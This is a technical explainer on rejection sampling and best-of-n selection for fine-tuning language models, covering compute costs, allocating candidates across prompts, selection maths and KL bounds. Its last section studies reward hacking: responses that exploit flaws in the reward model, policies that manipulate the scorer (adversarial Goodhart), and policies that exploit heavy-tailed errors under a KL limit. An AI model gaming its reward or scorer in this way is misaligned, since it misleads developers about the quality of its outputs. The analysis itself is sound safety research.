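Selecting attempts for good answers can improve a model's answers but also make it call tools less often. In a later experiment, *CacheRL* (2026) used GPT-5 to grade 1,527 recorded tool-use attempts and kept the 673 whose answers scored at least 3 out of 5. Adding them to 3,689 existing examples raised the validation reward from 0.432 to 0.607, but training on the 673 alone cut the share of prompts on which the model called a tool from 83% to 52%. The selected attempts averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original data, partly because the source pool had already excluded attempts with more than five calls.

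Two 2026 experiments found that a rejection-sampling stage helped a small model much more than a large one. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a three-stage pipeline with rejection-sampling SFT in the middle and DPO at the end. Leaving out the middle stage lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.8% to 37.1%. A 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.8%, which might be noise. Leaving out the stage also removed a round of training, and neither experiment had a control trained on randomly selected responses, so some of the smaller model's 5.7-point drop may come from the lost training rather than the lost selection.

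Yu and colleagues drew eight attempts at each of 710 weather questions at a temperature of 0.8. A verifier gave full credit to 32% of the 4B model's attempts and 55% of the 27B model's. The researchers kept at most two successful attempts per question, preferring those with fewer code errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. On held-out questions, fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.394 to 0.498 for the 4B model and from 0.648 to 0.675 for the 27B model.

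A strong model has less room to improve, which probably explains part of this pattern. But a weak model doesn't always gain. Tang and colleagues sampled eight rankings for each of 6,000 prompts, and their verifier accepted a ranking only if its top video was the one the user had actually engaged with. The 1.7B model's ranking score was 0.225 before fine-tuning on the accepted responses and 0.223 after. The 8B model's score fell from 0.237 to 0.211, a statistically significant loss over 400 test users. On the separate group of users used to choose the checkpoint, the same 8B model improved from 0.217 to 0.254, so a developer who looked only at that group would have reported a success.

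The verifier's all-or-nothing rule may have been part of the problem. Tang and colleagues also trained the 8B model with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, again with eight responses each. A reward that gave partial credit for second to fifth place raised the score to 0.277, while one that counted only first place left it at 0.232. Rejection sampling with a reward model uses graded scores to choose a winner, so it might lose less information, though SFT would still treat every winner alike.

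Many developers run reinforcement learning after rejection sampling, and a better SFT model isn't always a better starting point for it. For *DR Tulu* (2025), an open model that researches questions and writes long answers, the developers sampled from their SFT model, filtered the results with criteria modelled on the reward they later used in reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned on what remained. This improved the SFT model, but reinforcement learning produced a better final model when it started from the original SFT checkpoint, so they used that one.

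Yu and colleagues found that starting reinforcement learning from a rejection-sampled model instead of the base model lowered their 4B model's score from 0.572 to 0.521 but raised their 27B model's score from 0.687 to 0.708. They chose checkpoints on the same 125 questions that produced these scores, so the 27B difference in particular is uncertain. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of successes may cause such losses by leaving the policy with less variety for reinforcement learning to explore.

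The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* gives a more favourable result. The model averaged 60.37 on a set of maths benchmarks after one phase of reinforcement learning, and 62.24 after a round of rejection sampling followed by a second phase. Because the second phase added training too, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejection-sampling round.

### Generating and scoring the candidates

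For 100,000 prompts with 16 candidates each and 400 tokens per candidate, the policy generates 640 million tokens. If the developer keeps one response per prompt, 40 million of those tokens, or 6.25%, enter the training set.

A common approximation gives a sense of the computation. Running a model with $P$ parameters takes about $2P$ arithmetic operations per token, and training it takes about $6P$. With $M$ prompts, responses of $L$ tokens, and a reward model the same size as the policy, the approximate costs are

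$$\text{generation} = 2PMnL, \qquad \text{scoring} = 2PMnL, \qquad \text{one pass of SFT} = 6PML.$$

Generation and scoring together therefore take $2n/3$ times as many operations as one pass of SFT. This count excludes the prompts, which the policy and the reward model also have to process.

| n | Tokens generated | Share kept | Generation and scoring, relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 million | 25% | 2.7 times |
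| 8 | 320 million | 12.5% | 5.3 times |
| 16 | 640 million | 6.25% | 10.7 times |
| 32 | 1.28 billion | 3.1% | 21.3 times |

A reward model a tenth the size of the policy would nearly halve these ratios. Long responses increase the compute needed for all three steps equally. With a verifier, the share kept also depends on how often responses pass. Tang and colleagues generated 48,000 rankings for each model and kept about 4% of them, 1,940 for the smaller model and 1,912 for the larger.

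Counting operations understates the time that generation takes. The reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, but the policy must generate them one after another, and the processor has to read the policy's weights from memory for each new token. Generating many responses in parallel lets each read serve all of them. Memory usually limits how many can be generated at once, because each response needs its own key-value cache. The cache stores the vectors that the attention layers computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't recompute them at every step.

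Rejection sampling has an advantage here because all n candidates start with the same prompt and can share its cache. For a prompt of $P_x$ tokens and responses of $L$ tokens, the cache must hold $n(P_x + L)$ tokens without sharing and $P_x + nL$ with it. The general-English examples in Llama 3's fine-tuning data average 657 tokens of context and 317 tokens of response. For 16 candidates of that size, sharing reduces the cache from about 15,600 tokens to 5,700, so roughly 2.7 times as many responses fit in the same memory. The policy also processes the prompt only once.

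For Llama 3, Meta used PagedAttention, which lets candidates share the cache for their prompt. It divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as a response grows, instead of reserving space for the longest possible response. Meta also set a maximum response length so that memory wouldn't run out partway through a response and force the system to move caches elsewhere. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that these measures together more than doubled the throughput of rejection sampling, but it gives no separate figure for prompt sharing. Sharing should help most in long conversations with short replies, and only a little when a brief question leads to thousands of tokens of reasoning.

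Developers can also reduce the computation per model by training several models on one pool of candidates. Dong and colleagues tried this with a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, which started with an average test reward of −1.23. Training on its own selected responses raised the reward to 0.210, and training on responses selected from LLaMA-7B's output raised it to 0.739.

### Spending more candidates on some prompts

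Drawing the same number of candidates for every prompt is simple but wasteful. In Tang and colleagues' data, the 1.7B model produced an acceptable response for 62% of prompts with 10 videos to rank, but for 13% of those with 100. The easy prompts often needed fewer than eight candidates, while most of the hard ones needed more.

Yao and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed budget, which they call GVM (gradient variance minimization). When they apply it to RAFT, the method becomes GVM-RAFT. Each training step estimates the direction in which to change the weights from a limited number of correct responses, and the estimate is noisy when a prompt has few of them. Suppose prompt $i$ gets $n_i$ candidates, of which a fraction $p_i$ pass the verifier, and let $G_i$ be the typical size of the change that one correct response would make to the weights. The prompt then yields about $n_i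 p_i$ correct responses, and the total noise is at most

$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i n_i}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The best division is the one where moving a candidate from one prompt to another no longer reduces the sum. This happens when $G_i^2/(p_i n_i^2)$ is the same for every prompt, so

$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

If two prompts have the same $G_i$, one that the policy solves 1% of the time gets five times as many candidates as one it solves 25% of the time. That would spend much of the budget on problems the policy can't solve or whose answer key is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty for very low pass rates, with two settings $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \geq 2$:

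$$n_i = N \cdot \frac{G_i \big/ \sqrt{p_i + \alpha/p_i^{\beta-1}}}{\sum_l G_l \big/ \sqrt{p_l + \alpha/p_l^{\beta-1}}}.$$

For three prompts with equal $G_i$ and a budget of 96 candidates, the rule gives the following, where the last column uses $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 2$ for illustration:

| Pass rate | Equal split | Rule without penalty | Rule with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 32 | 8 | 27 |
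| 25% | 32 | 15 | 45 |
| 1% | 32 | 73 | 24 |

With these settings, a prompt with a pass rate of 10% would get the most candidates, and the number falls off on either side.

The developer doesn't know $p_i$ and $G_i$ in advance, so Yao and colleagues estimate them from a trial batch of 8 or 32 responses per prompt. They recalculate the split every ten training steps. They compared the method with an equal split on two Qwen maths models, averaging accuracy over five benchmarks. The 1.5B model scored 36.4% with the equal split and 39.6% with their method, while the 7B model scored 49.1% with both. Adding the rule to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also samples a group of responses per prompt, raised the two models' accuracy by 2.3 and 0.8 points.

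They also report that the 1.5B model learned two to four times faster, measured in training steps. The trial batch is as large as the average number of candidates that each prompt then receives. Unless the trial responses are reused for training, the method generates about twice as many responses per step, so a twofold speed-up in steps saves almost no generation. The fourfold speed-up, which they saw with 32 candidates, would still save about half.

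Other rules are possible. Tong and colleagues' DART-Math, for example, keeps sampling until each problem has a set number of correct answers.

GVM-RAFT doesn't transfer directly to a reward model, because a ranking of candidates has no pass rate. A developer could adapt the idea by drawing four candidates for every prompt, then using the remaining budget on the prompts whose four scores differ most. If all four score nearly the same, another twelve are unlikely to include a much better one.

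## What each additional candidate gains

If the score measures exactly what the developer wants, an extra candidate can't make the result worse, and probability theory gives the size of the gain. Real scores contain errors, and Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found in *From Curiosity to Caution* that these errors can make selected answers less accurate as the number of candidates, n, grows.

An extra candidate changes the result only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones. Since every candidate comes from the same policy, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The fifth candidate therefore replaces the previous best one time in five, and the 31st one time in 31.

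### The winner's rank

A response's quantile, $u$, is the fraction of the policy's own responses to the prompt that score no higher. Ignoring ties, the quantile of a single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the scores look like. The winner's quantile is below $u$ only if all n candidates' quantiles are, so

$$P(U_{\max} \leq u) = u^n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U_{\max}] = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

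On average, the best of 4 candidates beats 80% of the policy's responses, the best of 10 beats 91% and the best of 30 beats 97%. With $n$ candidates, the chance that the best one is in the policy's top tenth is $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 34% for 4 candidates, 65% for 10 and 96% for 30.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this idea to derive the probability of each response. Imagine all possible responses to a prompt laid along a line from 0 to 1, from the lowest score to the highest, with each taking up a length equal to its probability. Sampling a response is the same as picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n returns the response at the rightmost of n random points. If $F(y \mid x)$ is the right-hand end of a response's segment and $F^-(y \mid x)$ the left-hand end, the rightmost point falls in that segment with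 probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y \mid x)^n - F^-(y \mid x)^n.$$

The derivation assumes that the number of possible responses is finite and that no two of them have the same score.

Take a prompt with a poor, a fair and a good answer, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The segments end at 0.3, 0.9 and 1. With four candidates, the poor answer wins with probability $0.3^4 = 0.8\%$, the fair one with probability $0.9^4 - 0.3^4 = 64.8\%$ and the good one with probability $1 - 0.9^4 = 34.4\%$.

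Long responses each have a tiny probability, and the formula then simplifies. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, treat the scores as continuous, which gives

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = n\,u^{n-1}\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of each response by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the fraction of the model's responses that score lower, so no response can become more than n times as likely. For n = 10, the very best responses become ten times as likely and a median response becomes about fifty times less likely. Only responses above the 77th percentile become more likely.

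### From rank to score

The rank of the winner doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, but the gain in score does. If a prompt's scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's expected score is $\mu + \sigma m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, n\, \Phi(z)^{n-1} \varphi(z)\, dz.$$

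Here $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi$ is the fraction of the distribution below $z$. The integral has no simple solution for general n, but Chen and Tyler (1999) give the approximation $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/n})$, which is within 0.02 of the true value for every n used here. Rounded to two decimals, the true values are 1.03 for n = 4, 1.54 for 10, 1.77 for 16, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100.

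| Increase in n | Extra candidates | Gain in standard deviations | Gain per extra candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| 4 to 10 | 6 | 0.51 | 0.085 |
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 30 to 100 | 70 | 0.46 | 0.007 |

Going from 10 to 30 candidates, Meta's range for Llama 3, therefore raises the expected best score by half a standard deviation. The first four candidates gain twice as much. The standard deviation here is that of scores among responses to one prompt, which may be much smaller than the standard deviation over a whole dataset.

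The gains shrink because high scores become rare very quickly under a bell curve. The fraction of responses more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean falls roughly like $e^{-z^2/2}$. The best of n candidates tends to lie where about one response in n scores higher, and setting $e^{-z^2/2} = 1/n$ gives

$$z \approx \sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

This formula is more accurate for the growth rate of the expected gain than for its value. At n = 100 it gives 3.03, about half a standard deviation too high. But it explains why each additional standard deviation takes many more candidates than the last. An expected gain of one standard deviation takes about 4 candidates, a gain of two takes about 27, and a gain of three takes roughly 450.

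Scores may not follow a bell curve, so the next table gives the winner's expected lead over the average response, in standard deviations, for three distributions. The uniform distribution has a hard upper limit, and the exponential distribution has a longer upper tail than the bell curve.

| n | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
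| 16 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.38 |
| 30 | 1.62 | 2.04 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 |

The shape of the reward distribution hardly matters with four candidates, but it matters a great deal with 30. A uniform distribution limits the gain to 1.73 standard deviations, and the gain has already passed four-fifths of that by n = 10. With an exponential tail, the gain grows like $\ln n$ without limit, so each tripling of n adds about 1.1 standard deviations.

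Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that most reward models have no upper limit on their scores, because their last layer can output any number. That doesn't guarantee that the scores of responses to a particular prompt have a long tail. If every sampled answer to a factual question is correct and complete, additional candidates may not be much better.

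### How far selection moves the responses

The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the policy measures how unusual the selected responses are. Treating the scores as continuous, the calculation needs only the winner's quantile:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The first term comes from the factor n. The second comes from $u^{n-1}$, since the average of $\ln u$ for the winner is $-1/n$.

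The win rate is the chance that the best-of-n winner outscores a fresh response from the policy, counting ties as half. If we draw n + 1 responses, use n of them for best-of-n and keep one for comparison, each is equally likely to score highest. Without ties, best-of-n therefore wins $n/(n+1)$ of the time. Ties can only reduce this. Beirami and colleagues prove that both expressions are upper bounds.

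| n | Expected normal maximum | KL bound (nats) | Win-rate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.43 | 96.8% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 98.5% |

Going from 16 to 64 candidates raises the win rate by about four percentage points and the KL bound by 1.3 nats. The win rate has almost reached its ceiling, but the selected responses keep becoming less typical of the policy.

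The win rate in the table is also based on the reward model's own scores. Human raters preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to ordinary ones 68% of the time, while the reward model would in theory score them higher 98.5% of the time. The gap comes from disagreement among raters and errors in the reward model.

All these figures describe the selected responses, which form the training set. They don't measure how far the policy will move when the developer fine-tunes it on those responses.

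### Prompts with few distinct answers

The KL expression is not exact, though researchers had long used it as if it were. Beirami and colleagues show this with a policy that gives two answers equal probability. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$. As n grows, best-of-n therefore almost always returns the better answer, and the divergence approaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. It can't go higher, because an answer's probability can at most double from one half to one. At n = 30, however, the expression gives 2.43 nats.

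The expression overstates the change because it counts differences between quantiles that belong to the same response. In the two-answer case, every point in the upper half of the line returns the same text, so pushing the rightmost point from around 0.75 towards 1 with best-of-n doesn't change the output. Mroueh makes the same argument using the data-processing inequality, a general theorem that merging outcomes can never increase KL divergence. His proof also allows different responses to share a score, provided that winners with a given score are distributed like the policy's ordinary responses with that score.

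The win rate also has a lower ceiling of 75% in this case, because best-of-n ties with the policy half the time even if it always returns the better answer.

For most long responses, the expression is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the expression exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. If a policy gives each token of a 300-token response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. If no other response is more likely, the error at n = 30 is negligible.

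The exceptions are prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", which Beirami and colleagues tested with Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The expression was already well above their better bound at around 20 candidates. They propose estimating the divergence from the probability $\varepsilon$ that the policy gives to the winning response. A simple version is

$$\ln \frac{1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

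For a winner with probability one half and n = 30, this correctly gives 0.69 nats. For very unlikely winners it gives $\ln n$, which is almost one nat too high. Their full estimator corrects this error. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests suggest that the full estimator doesn't fall below the true divergence on average, but their paper doesn't prove this.

On such prompts, further candidates are mostly duplicates. If the best available answer has probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of drawing it at least once in $n$ candidates is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and further candidates can't improve the result after that. An answer with probability 10% turns up in 96% of batches of 30, but one with probability 0.1% turns up in only 3%, so the result may stay the same from $n = 30$ to several hundred before improving suddenly.

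Drawing candidates with different wording doesn't always improve the selected response. Suppose the policy phrases the answer "Paris" in thousands of ways, all equally good to a reader but with slightly different scores. The KL expression is then close to exact, and best-of-30 shifts the response distribution by 2.43 nats but gains almost nothing. A developer who measures only the KL divergence or the reward model's win rate would miss this, because neither depends on the size of the score differences. The standard deviation of the scores for each prompt does.

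### Comparison with the KL-regularized optimum

The KL-regularized optimum of RLHF multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which depends on the size of the score. Best-of-n multiplies it by $n u^{n-1}$, which depends only on the score's rank.

With normally distributed scores, the two are easy to compare. Multiplying a bell curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ moves its mean up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its width unchanged. The divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so at a divergence of $D$ the gain is

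$$\sigma\sqrt{2D}.$$

Mroueh proves that if the original policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, a policy at KL divergence $D$ from it can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. Best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.40 nats, at which the limit is 1.67 standard deviations. It gains 1.54, or 92% of the limit, compared with 91% at n = 4 and 93% at n = 100. Even a perfect reinforcement-learning algorithm could therefore achieve an expected score only slightly higher than best-of-n at the same divergence.

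Best-of-n comes even closer to the optimum when the goal is win rate. Gui and colleagues derive the policy with the highest win rate at each divergence from the base model. It weights each response by $e^{cu}$, where $u$ is the quantile of the response's score rather than the raw score, and $c$ is set by the divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the optimum wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-n wins 66.7%. These figures hold for any continuous distribution of scores, because a win rate depends only on which response scores higher.

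Other results concern the expected score and need stronger assumptions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum become equivalent as responses get longer. The proof assumes that the policy picks each token independently of the others, that the reward is a sum over tokens, and that n grows exponentially with length, as $e^{m\delta}$ for $m$ tokens and a fixed divergence of $\delta$ per token. For 300 tokens and a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, n would be about $10^{13}$. The proof also shows only that the divergence per token between the two distributions vanishes, so the total over a long response needn't be small.

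Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, replace the assumption of independent tokens with one where each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and the reward is a sum over neighbouring contexts. This is closer to a real language model, but a reward model that scores a whole answer doesn't add up local scores. n must also still grow exponentially.

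They also work out when the two distributions match exactly for a single output. The factor $n u^{n-1}$ must be proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which requires

$$u = e^{(r-b)/(\beta(n-1))} \qquad \text{for } r \leq b.$$

Best-of-n reaches the limit only if the scores have a ceiling $b$ and become exponentially rarer the further they fall below it. A bell curve doesn't have this shape, which is why best-of-n fell 8% short of the limit at n = 10.

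Yang and colleagues' numerical tests on randomly generated policies and rewards suggest that best-of-n often comes close to the optimum. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats, which can be a substantial difference. Random rewards may also produce closer matches than real ones, which can leave large gaps between a few good responses and the rest.

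*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example of such a gap. Three answers have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The middle answer is barely better than the worst, but best-of-n treats it as a clear winner over it. At n = 10, the distributions are as follows:

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
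| Policy | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 6% | 54% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Optimum at the same divergence | 25% | 13% | 62% | 0.53 |

Much of best-of-10's divergence comes from replacing the worst answer with the middle one. Best-of-n gets close to the optimum only at around n = 50, when the best answer is usually among the candidates. The paper's remedy is to choose among the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The resulting distribution's divergence from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

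Mroueh gives a bound for finite n when scores are limited to a fixed range. It contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$, but as the allowed divergence rises with n, another factor grows faster than this one shrinks. At n = 100 the bound is at least 57 nats, which is too loose for practical use.

Whether best-of-n is near-optimal therefore depends on the goal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for imperfect reward models. Earlier theoretical work had found best-of-n suboptimal for the expected true reward, but they prove that with a well-chosen n it is optimal for the win rate, as long as the reward model ranks pairs of the policy's responses accurately. They prefer the win rate because developers usually have only comparisons to learn from. That is a good reason when comparisons are the only data,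 but the win rate doesn't measure how much better one response is than another, which may matter a lot to a developer when a prompt has one excellent answer and many mediocre ones.

Best-of-n is near-optimal for a given divergence, but another method can achieve a higher win rate with the same average number of candidates. A developer could keep drawing until a response scores in the top tenth of the policy's responses, which takes ten draws on average. Beirami and colleagues' formulas give this method a win rate of 95%, compared with 91% for best-of-10, but a divergence of 2.30 nats instead of 1.40. If the threshold were lowered enough to bring the divergence down to 1.40 nats, the win rate would fall to 88%. The better choice is therefore a threshold when computation is scarce and best-of-n when the developer wants to stay close to the policy.

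### Checking the theory against measured scores

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues plotted the maximum and median reward among 1 to 100 samples, averaged over their training prompts. The median stayed level while the maximum kept rising, and they described the widening gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best response.

The theory predicts both curves. At n = 1 the maximum and the median are the same response. If each prompt's scores follow a bell curve, the gap between them grows as $m_n$ times the average standard deviation. Under that assumption, the gap at n = 10 is 61% of the gap at n = 100, and at n = 30 it is 81%.

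A rising maximum is weak evidence about the shape of the score distribution, since any scores that vary will produce one. The level median is stronger evidence. If scores had a long upper tail, the median curve would start high and fall as n grew, because a single sample averages well above the distribution's median. With exponential scores, the drop would be 0.31 standard deviations. A level curve suggests that the scores for a typical prompt were roughly symmetric, which rules out a distribution as skewed as the exponential but doesn't distinguish a normal distribution from a bounded one.

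Dong and colleagues' RAFT experiments allow a rough check. At a temperature of 1.0, the best of 8 responses from their starting model had an average reward of 2.48, and the best of 32 averaged 3.43. If rewards are normally distributed, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.47 and an average of 0.39 for a single response. The measured average was 0.77 at a temperature of 0.85, and it would plausibly be somewhat lower at 1.0.

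Going from 8 to 32 candidates raises the expected maximum of draws from a standard normal distribution by 45%, but it raised the trained model's improvement by only 10%. The model with eight candidates may have made up much of the difference by training for more rounds.

A developer can measure the gain from each candidate without assuming any distribution. After scoring a batch of responses to a prompt, the developer averages the highest score over all possible subsets of a given size. For the four answers about the sky, which scored 2.1, 1.2, 0.4 and −1.3, this gives:

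| n | Average highest score | Gain from the last candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | – |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 0.23 |

An estimate from one prompt is very noisy. Scoring 64 candidates for each of a few hundred prompts would give a usable curve up to n = 64, and separate curves for different kinds of prompt would show where more candidates still raise the score.

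## When more candidates make the selected responses worse

A reward model's score mixes quality with error, so a candidate can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it. Drawing more candidates helps while the highest scores come mostly from quality, but it can make the selected responses worse once those scores come mostly from error.

### Errors that only waste candidates

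Some scoring errors don't change which responses are selected. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that rates every response too high by the same amount.

Random noise does have a cost. Suppose the score is $X + Z$, where $X$ is quality and $Z$ is independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. A response that scores $s$ then has an expected quality of

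$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}.$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, half of a score's distance from the mean comes from quality, on average. The standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of quality, so best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 standard deviations of quality. True quality rises by half of that, 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the scores had no noise.

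This amount of noise is realistic. If scores and quality have a correlation of $\rho$, the scorer ranks a pair of responses correctly with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. When noise and quality have equal variance, $\rho = 0.71$ and the accuracy is 75%, about what Dong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured for their reward models. Some of the errors they measured came from inconsistent raters, so the real noise may be smaller.

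In this model, the gain in quality is always $\rho$ times the gain under a perfect score. The noisy scorer needs about 100 candidates to do as well as a perfect one does with 16, but every further candidate still helps on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They point out that if this were the only effect, quality would never fall as the score rose.

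### Errors that reverse the gain

The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If quality and error follow equal bell curves, a score of 10 most likely comes from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because a value of 10 from either one alone is far rarer. If errors are heavy-tailed, so that their probability falls only as a power of their size, a score of 10 most likely comes from an ordinary response with an error of nearly 10. In that case, as n grows and the winning score rises, the winner's quality falls back towards the average, so selection stops helping, though the winner is no worse than a random response.

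For the winner to be worse than a random response, the errors have to favour bad responses. Suppose a scorer is perfect except for one response in 1,000, which exploits a flaw in it. Such an exploit outscores everything else but has a quality two standard deviations below average. Best-of-n then gives:

| n | Chance that an exploit wins | Average quality of the winner | Without exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
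| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.92 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.08 | 2.51 |
| 300 | 26% | 1.61 | 2.88 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.07 | 3.24 |

Average quality peaks near n = 80, but it would peak at about n = 13 if exploits were ten times as common. At n = 30, average quality still looks good, but exploits make up 3% of the selected responses, thirty times their share of the policy's output. A developer who checks only the average could miss them.

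Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant to classify these failures. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where scores track quality less closely. Causal Goodhart occurs when the reward model favors a feature, such as length, that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warn that their results may not extend to systems that can.

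A KL limit doesn't rule out these failures, because it restricts how far the policy moves, not how large the errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that in reinforcement learning, a policy facing heavy-tailed errors can raise its average proxy reward without increasing its KL divergence, by exploiting the scorer less often but more severely. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this. However, bounding the scores wouldn't help best-of-n, because squeezing them all into the range 0 to 1 leaves their order unchanged, and best-of-n would still select the same exploit.

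### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding the peak takes many quality judgements, which are expensive to collect from people, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, ran best-of-n with each proxy, and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

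On average, the gold score of the winners rose and then fell as n grew. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score as

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The first term matches the theory for a perfect or merely noisy score, in which the gain grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. Gao and colleagues attribute the second term mostly to extremal Goodhart. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is better evidence than a fit to the data they used to choose it.

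The gain peaks where its derivative, $a - 2bd$, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

To convert this to a number of candidates, set the best-of-n divergence $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ equal to $d^{*2}$. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which is about 147 candidates. With $b = 0.5$, it is at 1 nat, or about 6 candidates. The full curves are:

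| n | Gain with b = 0.25 | Gain with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

Doubling $b$ halves the best possible gain, but it cuts the best $n$ by a factor of more than 20. The curve is also flat around its peak when plotted against the logarithm of $n$. With $b = 0.25$, drawing 30 candidates gives 95% of the maximum gain, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by drawing far fewer candidates than the best $n$.

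Gao and colleagues found that $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, presumably because its answers were already better before selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The best n in this experiment therefore depended much more on the reward model than on the policy.

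Individual prompts are far less orderly than the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
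| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

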